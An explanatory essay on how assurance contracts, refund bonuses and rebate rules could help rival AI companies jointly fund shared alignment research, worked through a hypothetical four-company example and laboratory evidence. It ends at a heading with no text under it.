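# Assurance contracts, refund bonuses and matching rules for jointly funding AI alignment research

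## Why would AI companies underfund research that helps them all?

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control (UK AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Universities, charities and governments pay for some of this work. Much of the rest happens inside AI companies, meaning the firms that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

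Much of this research becomes public. When a company publishes a way to catch a model that deceives its users, rival companies can use the method immediately without paying for it. So each company has a reason to want such work done and to hope that another company pays. Economists have studied this public goods problem since the 1950s, and some have designed fundraising mechanisms to get around it. Whether those mechanisms would help a handful of rival AI companies depends partly on what research the companies would fund anyway.

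### What a company pays for by itself

AI companies can profit from plenty of safety work, because preventing frequent accidents that annoy customers helps them compete. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo to the US government, expects companies to fix the failures that reduce their profits, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad advice or a self-driving car that crashes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the same point about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Unreliable models sell badly to banks, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its competitors.

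Even here, an AI company may not capture all of the benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier decides how much safety training to do, each agency bargains with it over the fee, and the agencies then add training of their own. An agency's reputation suffers when the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, so a safer model is valuable to the agency. But the supplier gains only through the fees it negotiates, which capture part of the value of the extra training, so it may invest too little. The rest of the value goes to the supplier's customers, and a better contract with them could in principle fix the problem. Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

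### What all of them can use

Trout argues that because catastrophes are rare and hard to predict, work on preventing them brings no dependable advantage over competitors, and a start-up under pressure to show growth will put it off. Companies also have less reason to fund exploratory research, because they pay for it up front and much of the benefit goes to others. The usual example in this field is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers published it in 2017, companies have refined it ever since, and Trout describes it as still central to the most advanced systems.

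The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private investors put less into ideas than society would like because ideas are easy to copy. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for AI companies to release small open versions of their models, applies this reasoning to AI. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies it to evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. If a test's maker keeps a fraction α of the test's total value, it will keep improving the test until α times the total benefit of one more dollar of spending equals one dollar. If α is a quarter, the maker stops when another dollar would still bring $4 of benefit to everyone combined. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on α, which can't be read from a company's accounts.

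AI companies do fund some safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability work. It found that the companies' research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. The direct evidence that companies spend too little is thin. Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. But the survey doesn't show how much safety research would be efficient, and a company can close a team for reasons unrelated to its rivals' spending. The case that companies underfund this research rests mostly on their incentives.

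Those incentives arise because published research is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as one that a party can use without leaving less for others, and that people who did not pay cannot be kept from using. A stable climate is the standard example. Satellite networks can also be used without leaving less for others, but their owners can exclude people who don't pay, so economists class them as club goods. An alignment method can be either kind, depending on whether its owner publishes it. A company that keeps a method secret can recover some of its cost, but then the method makes nobody else's models safer. "Shared safety research" here means published work on making AI safe and aligned, with results that every company can use regardless of who paid.

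AI companies may be reluctant to share safety research with rivals. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some of it also makes models more capable, which gives a company a reason to keep it private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international meeting of scientists, identifies "areas of mutual interest" where collaborating carries little risk. It offers the comparison of Boeing and Airbus, which exchange safety information even though they compete for orders. Focusing on such areas removes an objection to sharing, but it doesn't settle who pays for the research. It may even make that harder to settle, because no company has a competitive reason to fund research that gives none of them an edge.

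### A programme worth $140m that nobody buys

In a hypothetical example, a shared research programme costs $100m and produces nothing useful with less funding. Four AI companies would benefit, and each knows what the results would be worth to it in dollars.

| Company | Value of the programme | One possible share of the cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50m | $36m | $14m |
| B | $40m | $29m | $11m |
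| C | $30m | $21m | $9m |
| D | $20m | $14m | $6m |
| Total | $140m | $100m | $40m |

The values have to come from somewhere, since the programme gives none of the four an advantage over the others. One source is the fear of a common disaster. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) set out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms race to build more capable AI while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both for good. Progress in safety is then worth money to each of them, whoever made it. (In the model safety advances for free, so it shows why a firm would value the research and is silent on who would fund it.)

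No company in the table would pay $100m alone, because even A would lose $50m by doing so. If A valued the programme at $120m, A would buy it and the other three would benefit for free. The political economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". These four companies have no such member, but together they would be $40m better off if they split the cost so that each paid less than the programme was worth to it. Equal shares of $25m would fail because the programme is worth only $20m to D.

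The $140m also leaves out the benefit to people outside the four companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to spend on preventing them. The programme might be worth far more than $140m to the public, but a deal among the four companies would not reflect that value unless someone outside the industry contributed money.

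### Two reasons to pay nothing

Suppose the companies send money with no refunds if the total falls short. Whether D should pay its $14m then depends on what it expects the other three to do.

| What A, B and C pay between them | D pays nothing | D pays $14m |
|---|---|---|
| $100m or more | gains $20m | gains $6m |
| At least $86m but less than $100m | gains nothing | gains $6m |
| Less than $86m | gains nothing | loses $14m |

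The top row shows free riding, where D pays nothing because it expects the others to pay enough anyway. D's hope is plausible because A, B and C together value the programme at $120m, so they could cover the whole cost and still come out ahead. A can't count on this, because the other three value the programme at only $90m and would not fund it without A. In this example, the company with the least at stake has the strongest temptation to free ride.

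The bottom row is the assurance problem. D holds back because it expects the others to fall short, which would waste its $14m. D isn't free riding, because it doesn't expect the others to fund the research without it. An outsider who saw D pay nothing could not tell which row explained its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the same name for both situations, but notes that when nobody produces the good, there is a free rider problem without any free riding.

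In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) distinguishes the temptation to free ride from the fear that others won't contribute, crediting Amartya Sen and the philosopher David Schmidtz. He imagines a town that must build a dike six feet high before a flood, where anything lower is useless. A person who works while the others stay at home loses 100. If everyone works, each person gains 900, and a person who stays at home while the others work gains 950. Even if everyone in town is too principled to knowingly free ride, the dike may not get built, because nobody knows this about their neighbours. If each person expects the others to stay at home, each stays at home too, to avoid wasting effort on a dike that won't be finished, and the town floods.

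The same can happen to the four companies. Suppose A's board has resolved never to free-ride on its rivals' research and is ready to pay $36m. If A believes the other three will raise at most $40m, its payment would bring the total to only $76m, too little for the programme to go ahead. A therefore keeps its money, and so do B, C and D if they think the same way. Public shaming wouldn't help, because A already wants to pay but has no reason to expect enough from the others. A promise of refunds would do little to persuade D to pay if D is in the top row and expects the programme to go ahead regardless. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) makes this point about crowdfunding, where refunding donors if a campaign misses its target solves the assurance problem but does not fully solve free riding.

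In economics, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. All four companies paying nothing is an equilibrium, because any one of them would have to pay the full $100m to change the outcome. The shares in the first table are also an equilibrium. If A, B and C have paid exactly $86m, D is in the middle row and does best by paying. The companies' interests are the same in both cases, and only their expectations of each other differ. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that at intermediate levels of danger in their race, both firms racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and so is mutual restraint.

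All of this assumes that $99m buys nothing. That is reasonable for a dike and for some research, such as a large shared computing facility, but a pool of grants can grow or shrink by one grant at a time. If each dollar bought its proportional part of the programme, a dollar from A would return 50 cents to A and a dollar from D would return 20 cents to D, while the four companies together would get $1.40. Then no company would gain by paying, whatever it expected the others to do, and the equilibrium in which everyone pays would disappear. Tabarrok restricts his analysis to goods that come in lumps or whose proper size someone can work out in advance. Whether his remedy would work for alignment research depends a good deal on how lumpy that research is.

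### Samuelson's pessimism and the devices that challenge it

Paul Samuelson gave a reason to expect little from such remedies long before anyone proposed them. His 1954 paper "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" put the theory of public goods, which he called "collective consumption goods," into its modern form. His argument rests on the claim, quoted in Economic Sociology and Political Economy's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much the good is worth to him.

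Suppose an organiser asks each of the four companies what the programme is worth to it and divides the $100m cost in proportion to the answers. D would owe about $14m if it answered honestly, but only $4m if it reported a value of $5m. The other three would pay the difference, and each would still pay less than the programme is worth to it. But every company can understate its value. If they all report half, the answers add up to $70m, and the organiser concludes that the programme isn't worth its cost, although it is worth $140m to them. Samuelson inferred that "no decentralized pricing system" could determine the best amount of public goods. Tabarrok quotes him in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* and sums up the moral as the view that providing public goods is what governments are for.

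Samuelson's claim is about the best amount of funding, and people can fall short of that and still pay for something useful. Tabarrok separates finding out what people want from getting them to contribute, and his 1998 paper addresses how to get them to contribute. Somebody still has to decide that $100m is the right size for the programme. Once they have, three devices might raise the money.

In an assurance contract, a sponsor, which could be a foundation or a government, collects pledges only if they reach a set total, called the provision point. Otherwise it cancels or refunds them. A refund bonus is an extra payment that the sponsor makes to those who pledged, but only if the total falls short. Under a matching rule, the sponsor commits to add a set amount for each dollar that others give.

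Shared funds for alignment research already exist without assurance contracts, refund bonuses or matching rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27m that the UK AI Security Institute set up. OpenAI announced its $7.5m grant in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and wrote that safe artificial general intelligence "cannot be achieved by any single organization".

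A joint fund can reach its target without raising total spending on shared safety research by the same amount. Suppose the four companies' pledges do reach $100m, but A drops a plan to spend $30m on its own open research because the joint programme now covers the subject. Shared safety research has then gained only $70m of additional money, meaning spending that would not have happened without the mechanism. An assurance contract, refund bonus or matching rule should therefore be judged by whether it would raise the total that AI companies spend on shared safety research, not just the size of one fund.

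## How does an all-or-nothing pledge work?

To set up an assurance contract with the four companies, the sponsor describes the research programme, announces its $100m cost as the target (the provision point) and sets a deadline. Each company then signs a binding promise to pay some amount, or deposits the money in an account that the sponsor can't yet touch. If the pledges total $100m or more at the deadline, the sponsor collects the money and the research starts. If they total $99m, the sponsor cancels the pledges or returns the deposits, and no company has spent anything.

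*Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (Marks and Croson, 1998) describes an offer that the Niagara Mohawk Power Company made to its customers in upstate New York in 1995. Customers could choose to pay an extra fixed fee on their monthly electricity bills for a year. If enough of them joined, the company would build a renewable energy project. Otherwise it would refund the money.

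Tabarrok names E. R. Brubaker, who in 1975 supported using assurance contracts to pay for public goods, as an early advocate of the idea. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses a version in which each person pays either a fixed amount or nothing, and the good is provided if enough people pay. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyses one in which each person can offer any amount, which suits companies of different sizes better.

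### What the refund fixes and what it leaves

Suppose D is considering a pledge of $10m. With refunds, it loses nothing if the other three raise less than $90m, so it can pledge safely even if it doubts they will raise enough. The people in Tabarrok's flooded town stayed at home because they feared their effort would be wasted, and refunds remove that fear.

But if D expects the others to raise $100m without it, D still does better by keeping its money. And if D expects them to raise far less than $90m, a pledge makes no difference, so D has no particular reason to make one. The same contract can therefore have very different outcomes, and each row of this table is an equilibrium.

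| Pledges by A, B, C and D | Total | Gains to A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| $40m, $30m, $20m, $10m | $100m | $10m, $10m, $10m, $10m |
| $45m, $35m, $20m, nothing | $100m | $5m, $5m, $10m, $20m |
| Nothing from anyone | $0 | Nothing for anyone |

The companies' pledges of $40m, $30m, $20m and $10m total exactly $100m. If one of them cut its pledge by a dollar, the programme would collapse and that company would lose its $10m gain. If it raised its pledge, it would pay more for the same research. Each company is pivotal, meaning its payment decides whether the programme happens. If D pledges nothing and A, B and C cover the cost, only those three are pivotal. D gets the research for free, and the others can't punish it without losing the programme themselves.

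Any other split is also an equilibrium if it adds up to exactly $100m and no company pledges more than the programme is worth to it. A has the least room to free ride because the other three would pay at most $90m between them, so A has to contribute at least $10m to any deal that succeeds.

Nobody pledging is still an equilibrium, as it was without refunds, and the companies can also get stuck after making some pledges. Li, Liu and Swallow (2014), in *Assurance Payments for Multi-Unit Public Goods Provision*, explain that this happens whenever the pledges total less than the target minus the highest value that any member places on the good. Here that threshold is $50m, the $100m target minus the $50m the programme is worth to A. If each company pledged $10m, A would have to raise its own pledge to $70m to get the programme funded, which is more than the programme is worth to it. If each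 pledged $20m, A would only have to raise its pledge to $40m, and would do so.

Palfrey and Rosenthal found that every equilibrium without a refund remains one when a refund is added, and that new ones can appear. A company that expects the total to fall short of the target would withdraw a pledge it could lose, but it can leave a refundable one in place. But they also found that when people decide partly by chance, each equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which more people contribute on average. A refund bonus is meant to go further by giving D a reason to pledge even when it expects the others to fall short.

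### Why Bagnoli and Lipman expected the project to happen

Bagnoli and Lipman accepted that failure can be an equilibrium but argued that it isn't a plausible one. They assumed that the project comes in one size and that everyone knows what it is worth to everyone else. They then proved that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, the possible outcomes are exactly those in the "core", meaning outcomes that no subgroup could improve on for its members by acting alone. For the four companies, the core contains every split of the $100m in which no company pays more than the programme is worth to it. The theorem therefore predicts that the programme will go ahead, though D may pay nothing.

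The stricter definition excludes pledges that could never do better than a smaller one, such as a pledge of $50m or more by A, which would gain nothing at that price. It also requires each company's choice to remain the best if there is a tiny chance that the others pledge a different amount by mistake.

Suppose two companies each value a $100m programme at $60m, and both pledge nothing. If the other company's most likely mistake were to pledge the full $100m, pledging nothing would be the right response, because the programme would go ahead anyway. But that mistake is implausible, since $100m is far more than the programme is worth to either company, and Bagnoli and Lipman exclude it. Each company then knows that the other will pledge less than $60m, so a pledge of $40m or less can never complete the total. A pledge slightly above $40m might, and it is refunded if it doesn't, so both companies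 pledge more than $40m. If both pledge $45m, either would benefit from adding the missing $10m.

The proof for larger groups uses a similar idea. If the pledges fall short, the programme can succeed only if several companies mistakenly pledge more than they intended. The company with the largest gap between its pledge and its value can raise its pledge enough that one fewer mistake is needed. Because mistakes are rare, this makes success many times more likely, which outweighs the higher price the company would pay. The company therefore raises its pledge, so the shortfall was not a stable outcome.

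A company that sees almost no chance of pledges reaching $100m has very little reason to pledge, and the cost of a lawyer's time could outweigh it. Bagnoli and Lipman call complete information "a very strong assumption". A company that doesn't know what the programme is worth to its rivals will pledge less and accept some risk of failure, so the total may fall short. Bagnoli and Lipman note that slight uncertainty does little damage, but AI companies may disagree widely about the value of research that prevents a catastrophe, and each may keep its estimate to itself.

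The theorem also requires that the project have only one possible size. Suppose two companies could fund a first stage for $100m and a second stage for another $130m, and each values the first at $100m and the second at $70m. The second stage is worth building because it is worth $140m to them together and costs $130m. But if they pledge the full $230m, at least one of them pays $115m or more. That company can cut its pledge by $100m, and the remaining $130m still pays for the first stage. It loses $70m of benefit and saves $100m, so no set of pledges that funds both stages is an equilibrium.

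Bagnoli and Lipman propose raising the money in rounds, each with its own target, so that a company that holds back in one round stops all later rounds. They needed an even stricter definition of equilibrium to prove that this works. In *Voluntary provision of public goods* (1992), Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee tested the case of several units in the laboratory, and Li and colleagues report that the results fitted the theory less well than earlier results for a single unit. A research fund that can grow by one grant at a time faces the same difficulty. Its sponsor could announce a single $100m target, but the companies would have to believe that the sponsor would turn down $95m.

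### A target in money or in signatures

A sponsor can also require a certain number of signatories, as in Palfrey and Rosenthal's version, where everyone who joins pays the same. No number works in the four-company example. Four signatories would pay $25m each, more than the programme is worth to D. Three would pay about $33m each, too much for C, and two would pay $50m each, too much for B. A money target avoids the problem because A can pledge more than D.

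Requiring every company to sign can work if their fees differ. Suppose the sponsor asks the four companies for $40m, $30m, $20m and $10m and goes ahead only if all of them sign. Company D can no longer free ride, because if it refuses, the programme won't go ahead and it will lose a $10m gain. The mayor in Tabarrok's example similarly announces that work on the dike will start only if everyone in town agrees to help. Everyone helping is then an equilibrium, even if the townspeople are entirely selfish.

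The drawback of a unanimity rule is that D can now block the programme. With a money target, A, B and C could go ahead without D, because the programme is worth $120m to them. Now they need D's signature, and D can try to bargain, because they would still gain if D paid nothing, or even if they paid D $15m to sign. The rule changes much less for A, because the others could not have gone ahead without A under a money target either. D's threat works only if the others believe D would walk away from research worth $20m to it. A sponsor that offers fixed terms once, with a firm deadline, would give D less room to bargain.

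Requiring unanimity also creates many equilibria in which the pledge fails. Four companies can sign or refuse in 16 combinations. In 11 of these, at least two companies refuse, so no company can rescue the programme by signing alone, and all 11 are equilibria. The research is funded in only one equilibrium, where everyone signs. Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria for a group of 25, and the dike gets built in just one of them.

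If signing takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, most of these equilibria disappear, because people who expect the pledge to fail no longer bother to sign. Tabarrok points out that only two remain, one in which everyone signs and one in which nobody does. But doubt also becomes more likely to make the pledge fail. If B suspects that C won't sign, B won't bother to sign, and then C has no reason to sign either.

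The number of equilibria doesn't tell us how often people end up in each, and experiments suggest that requiring unanimity can help groups succeed. In *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods*, Alberti and Cartwright (2011) required groups to agree on what every member should contribute, as well as to contribute enough. Groups succeeded more often under this rule, though they needed a few repetitions to learn to coordinate. Their explanation is that each person's decision becomes more critical. In the 2016 journal version, they attribute the poor record of groups in earlier experiments to an inability to settle how to divide the cost. Four companies making a single deal would get no practice rounds, but a sponsor could propose the shares for them.

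A unanimity rule is riskier when nobody knows exactly how much is enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) compared groups in which only the total contribution mattered with groups in which the lowest contribution decided the result. Uncertainty about the threshold did more harm in the second kind of group, where nobody could make up for a member who gave too little.

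### What happens to money above the target

In the equilibria where the programme goes ahead, the pledges add up to exactly $100m. Companies that can't see each other's pledges may promise more than that in total. If they pledged $45m, $35m, $25m and $15m, the sponsor would have $20m too much, and the contract has to specify what happens to the excess. Economists call this part of the contract the rebate rule. It is separate from the refund that companies get when the total falls short.

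Marks and Croson tested three rebate rules in the laboratory. Groups of five people played for 25 rounds, and each member received 55 tokens per round, worth one cent each. If the group contributed at least 125 tokens, each member earned 50 cents. Otherwise, everyone got their tokens back. Four groups played under each rule.

| What happened to the surplus | Average total | Rounds that reached 125 | Rounds that hit exactly 125 |
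|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 124.5 | 63% | 34% |
| Returned in proportion to contributions | 124.9 | 59% | 7% |
| Spent on a further public good | 138.2 | 69% | 3% |

People gave significantly more when the surplus bought something useful, but they did not reach the target significantly more often. Totals varied much more under that rule, with a standard deviation of about 26 tokens against 4 when the surplus was lost, so some rounds overshot by a lot and others fell short. With only four groups per rule, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in success rates.

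When any surplus above the target was lost, an unnecessary token cost its owner a full cent, and about half of individual contributions were exactly 25 tokens, an equal share of the target. When the surplus went to a further public good, which gave each member back 0.4 cents per extra token, only 7% of contributions were exactly 25 tokens. Marks and Croson think this explains why two earlier experiments had different results. Groups hit the target exactly 54% of the time in the experiment where the surplus was lost, and 3% of the time in the one where it bought more of a public good. Spending the surplus on more research is the obvious choice for a research fund, and this evidence suggests it would bring in more money without making the fund more likely to reach its target.

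When pledges exceed the target, it is hard to return the surplus fairly. Suppose four companies pledge $45m, $25m, $15m and $15m, which is exactly enough. If the second company had pledged $45m instead, its extra $20m would be surplus. Returning all of it to that company would leave it paying $25m, while the other company that pledged $45m paid the full amount. Splitting it equally between those two would give half of the second company's extra money to a rival. Rouault and Zoroğlu (2025), in *Designing Rebate Rules in Public Goods Provision*, prove that no rule can both treat equal contributors equally and always protect a large contributor's extra money from this kind of redistribution.

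Rouault and Zoroğlu's compromise gives rebates only to those who pledged more than the average cost, which is $25m for four companies. With pledges of $45m, $35m, $25m and $15m, A would get back about $13.3m, B about $6.7m, and C and D nothing. A proportional rule would return $7.5m to A and $2.5m to D. The compromise lets large contributors get back more of any extra dollar they pledge, so it might encourage bigger pledges. However, Rouault and Zoroğlu take the pledges as given and leave that question to future experiments. The rule also moves large payments closer to an equal share, which is a drawback when the programme is worth $50m to A and $20m to D.

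### How groups behave in the laboratory

Marks and Croson's groups missed the target in more than a third of rounds, but only two of the 300 group decisions were the failure Tabarrok fears, an equilibrium in which the project goes unfunded. In the other failures, at least one member could have closed the gap and still made a profit. The totals moved closer to 125 over the 25 rounds.

These conditions were more favourable than those the four companies would face. The project was worth twice its cost to the group, while the research programme is worth only 1.4 times its cost, and people generally contribute more when the good is worth more relative to its cost. The groups also learned from failed attempts. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) gave people only one chance, which is closer to a one-off deal between companies. Coordination often failed,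 and imposing a threshold was "ineffective at best and often counterproductive" across a range of thresholds and refund rates.

Researchers also disagree about how much refunds add. Rouault and Zoroğlu read the earlier experiments and crowdfunding data as consistently showing that refunds raise contributions and help projects reach their targets. *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) reports a much smaller effect in an experiment where every contribution brought some return and reaching the threshold brought more. A pool of research grants might work similarly, doing some good at any size and more when fully funded. Almost all groups in the experiment reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised average contributions only slightly. Optional refunds, which people chose afterward, did relatively poorly. A sponsor that wants to offer refunds would do better to make them automatic.

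## What does a refund bonus change?

Under a plain assurance contract, company D has no reason to pledge when it expects the others to fall far short of the funding target. In 1998 Tabarrok proposed adding a refund bonus and called the result a dominant assurance contract. On Marginal Revolution he now uses "refund bonus" and "dominant assurance contract" interchangeably.

### Signing pays whatever the others do

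In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur offers the same contract to N people who would all benefit from a public good. If at least K of them sign, each signer pays a price S and the entrepreneur produces the good. If fewer than K sign, the entrepreneur pays each signer a bonus F. Anyone who refuses pays nothing and gets no bonus, but still benefits from the good if enough others sign.

Tabarrok first assumes that everyone values the good equally and that everyone knows this. To fit that assumption, suppose each of the four companies values the $100m research programme at $35m, which keeps the total at $140m. The sponsor asks each company for $25m, requires all four signatures, and promises each signer $1m if any company declines.

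| What the other three companies do | This company signs | This company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All three sign | gains $10m | gains nothing |
| At least one refuses | gains $1m | gains nothing |

Signing is better in both rows. This makes it a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever anyone else does. A company that doubts whether its rivals will sign now signs anyway to collect the $1m. Of the 16 combinations of signing and refusing, only the one where everyone signs is still an equilibrium.

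The bonus can be very small. In the model, its size doesn't matter as long as it exceeds the cost of signing, such as the lawyer's time. Tabarrok's entrepreneur works for profit and would charge each company just under $35m, collecting almost $140m for a programme that costs $100m. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down to $25m.

### Requiring fewer signatures

The outcome changes if the contract needs only three signatures. Three payments have to cover the $100m, so suppose each signer pays $34m. A company that expects two others to sign will sign too, because its signature completes the deal and earns it $1m. A company that expects fewer than two others to sign will also sign, to collect the bonus. But a company that expects all three others to sign will refuse, because it gets research worth $35m for free.

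So exactly three companies sign and the fourth free rides. There are four equilibria of this kind, one for each possible free rider, and the programme goes ahead in all of them. The bonus solves the assurance problem here but doesn't stop free riding. A free rider expects the pledge to succeed, so a bonus paid only on failure gives it no reason to sign.

The price has to stay below what the programme is worth to each signer. At $36m, the third company would lose $1m by completing the deal, so it refuses. Only two companies sign, so the contract fails and the sponsor pays them $1m each. An entrepreneur who knows everyone's values would never set such a price, but a sponsor who overestimates those values could.

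Tabarrok also considers goods that the entrepreneur can withhold from people who refuse to sign, such as a bridge. Signing is then the dominant strategy, however many signatures the contract needs. A sponsor could give alignment research only to signatories, but then it would no longer be shared safety research.

### When the companies differ

No single price suits the original four companies, which value the programme at $50m, $40m, $30m and $20m. But the sponsor could add the same $1m bonus to the unanimous deal in which they pay $40m, $30m, $20m and $10m. A company that signs then gains $10m if all the others sign and $1m if they don't, so signing is dominant again.

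To do this, the sponsor has to know roughly what the programme is worth to each company. If it misjudges D and asks for $22m, A, B and C still sign, D refuses, and the sponsor pays out $3m without any research being funded.

A unanimity rule also lets D hold out for better terms. The bonus makes this slightly more costly, because D now gives up $1m by refusing even if the deal would have collapsed anyway. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment by Tabarrok and the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas on a similar problem, in which a buyer needs assets from several owners. Owners who agreed to take part received a bonus if too few others did, and the bonuses reduced the holdout problem.

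### When nobody knows what the others would pay

Tabarrok's second model drops the assumption that everyone knows everyone's value. Each person knows only their own value and how values are distributed across the group. People sign if their value is above a cutoff and refuse otherwise. A higher price raises the cutoff and a higher bonus lowers it. The entrepreneur chooses the terms that maximise expected profit.

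Suppose that the values people place on the good are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the good costs nothing to produce. In a large group, the entrepreneur's best contract leads people to sign if they value the good at more than one half, and it requires about half the group to sign. Each person is as likely to sign as not, so the contract reaches its target only about half the time.

An entrepreneur accepts such poor odds because all the profit depends on signers being pivotal, which they all are when exactly K people sign. Tabarrok shows that expected profit, before production costs, equals the cutoff times K times the probability that exactly K people sign. That probability is highest when K is close to the number of people the entrepreneur expects to sign, and a target at that level is easy to miss.

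The formula gives a similar result for four companies. Suppose each company's value is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $50m, so that the programme's combined value to them averages $100m. One of the two equally profitable contracts needs three signatures, has a cutoff of $20m and succeeds 48% of the time. With a bonus of $5m, the price is about $16m, and the sponsor collects about $21m on average after paying any bonuses.

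A contract with no bonus and a price of about $13m has the same cutoff, odds and expected takings as the contract with the bonus. In this model, the bonus therefore raises no extra money when companies are already willing to sign. But it does rule out the equilibrium where nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to.

Three payments of $16m would also raise only $48m, less than half the cost of a $100m programme. Tabarrok notes that when the good costs something to produce, the entrepreneur demands more signatures and sets a higher cutoff, both of which make success less likely.

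This problem is worse for large groups, so four companies would lose less to it than a crowd would. For 100 people who each value a good at between $0 and $1, the formula gives an expected profit of about $2, though the good is worth about $50 to them in total. Tabarrok writes that profit grows in proportion to group size, but his formula implies that it grows with the square root, so quadrupling the group only doubles the profit.

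Contracts succeed much more often when people value the good similarly. In Tabarrok's other example, the values of 100 people follow a bell curve centred on 0.5. The entrepreneur requires all 100 signatures and sets terms so that anyone with a value above 0.243 signs. Tabarrok puts the chance of success at over 99%, but his figures fit a curve with a standard deviation of 1/12, which gives each person a 99.9% chance of signing and all 100 together about a 90% chance. Both estimates are far above one half. AI companies that disagree widely about the value of preventing a catastrophe would be closer to the even spread than to the bell curve.

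Tabarrok suggests that an entrepreneur could learn from a failed round who values the good above the cutoff, and then offer a better contract. He leaves open how this would change the first round. A company that expects a cheaper second offer has a reason to refuse the first.

### A bonus in proportion to the pledge

A fixed bonus suits people who all pay the same price. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) adapts the idea to pledges of any size. The sponsor sets aside a bonus pool, R. If the pledges miss the target, T, the sponsor returns them and divides the pool in proportion to what each company pledged, so a company that pledged a quarter of the total gets a quarter of the pool. *Crowdfunding Public Projects with Provision Point* (Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, 2016) restates Zubrickas's result, which takes only a few lines to derive.

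Take a company that values the programme at v and has pledged g, and suppose that all the pledges together come to exactly T. The programme goes ahead and the company gains v − g. If it had pledged a dollar less, the total would have missed the target, and the company would have collected its share of the pool, almost exactly R × g/T. A deeper cut would only reduce that share. The company therefore leaves its pledge alone if

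v − g ≥ R × g/T, which is the same as g ≤ v × T/(T + R).

This limits what each company will pledge. The companies can reach the target only if their limits add up to at least T. If V is what the programme is worth to all of them together, the limits add up to V × T/(T + R), which is at least T only if the bonus pool, R, is no more than V − T, the programme's total value minus its cost. For the four companies, the bonus pool can therefore be at most $40m.

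Pledges that fall short of the target are never an equilibrium, because some company could add a little to its pledge, stay below the target, and take a bigger share of the pool. If the sponsor keeps the surplus, pledges above the target aren't an equilibrium either, because a company could save money by pledging less. Under that rule, the pledges in any equilibrium must total exactly T.

| Bonus pool | Most that A, B, C and D will pledge | Sum of these limits | Equilibria |
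|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m, $40m, $30m, $20m | $140m | Many, and the programme fails in some |
| $10m | $45.5m, $36.4m, $27.3m, $18.2m | about $127m | Many, and the programme goes ahead in all |
| $40m | $35.7m, $28.6m, $21.4m, $14.3m | $100m | One |
| $60m | $31.25m, $25m, $18.75m, $12.5m | $87.5m | None |

A $10m pool rules out the outcome in which no company pledges, but D can still free ride. Pledges of $45m from A, $35m from B, $20m from C and nothing from D are an equilibrium. A gains $5m from the programme and would get at most $4.5m from the pool if it lowered its pledge and the programme went unfunded. B and C would lose more than A by doing the same.

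Larger bonus pools leave less room for free riding because they lower the limit on what each company will pay on another's behalf. Once the pool passes $20m, A, B and C can't cover the whole cost within their limits, so D has to contribute. With a pool of $30m, D pays at least $7.7m.

At $40m, the four limits add up to exactly $100m and only one set of pledges works. Each company pays about 71% of what the programme is worth to it. Zubrickas points out that these are Lindahl prices, under which people pay for a public good in proportion to their benefit from it. The companies would have reached the same split by reporting their values honestly and dividing the cost in proportion.

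But a pool of exactly $40m leaves no margin for error. A gains $14.3m if the programme goes ahead and would collect the same amount if the pledges fell just short, so it has no reason to prefer success. If the sponsor had overestimated the companies' total value by even $1m, there would be no equilibrium. A sponsor who isn't sure of the total would do better with a smaller pool, even though D might then pay less than its proportional share.

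With a pool of $60m, the four companies together gain more from failure ($60m) than from success ($40m). Suppose they pledge the same $35.7m, $28.6m, $21.4m and $14.3m. A could pledge a dollar less and collect $21.4m from the pool instead of gaining $14.3m from the research. Each of the other three would also gain by pledging slightly less. The pledges never settle, because each company wants the largest possible share of the pool without the pledges reaching the total needed.

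The ceiling on the bonus pool depends on what the programme is worth to the companies, even if it is worth far more to everyone else. A government that valued the research at $1bn might be willing to risk a $60m bonus pool, but a pool that large would undermine the pledge.

### Why a bonus that nobody collects matters

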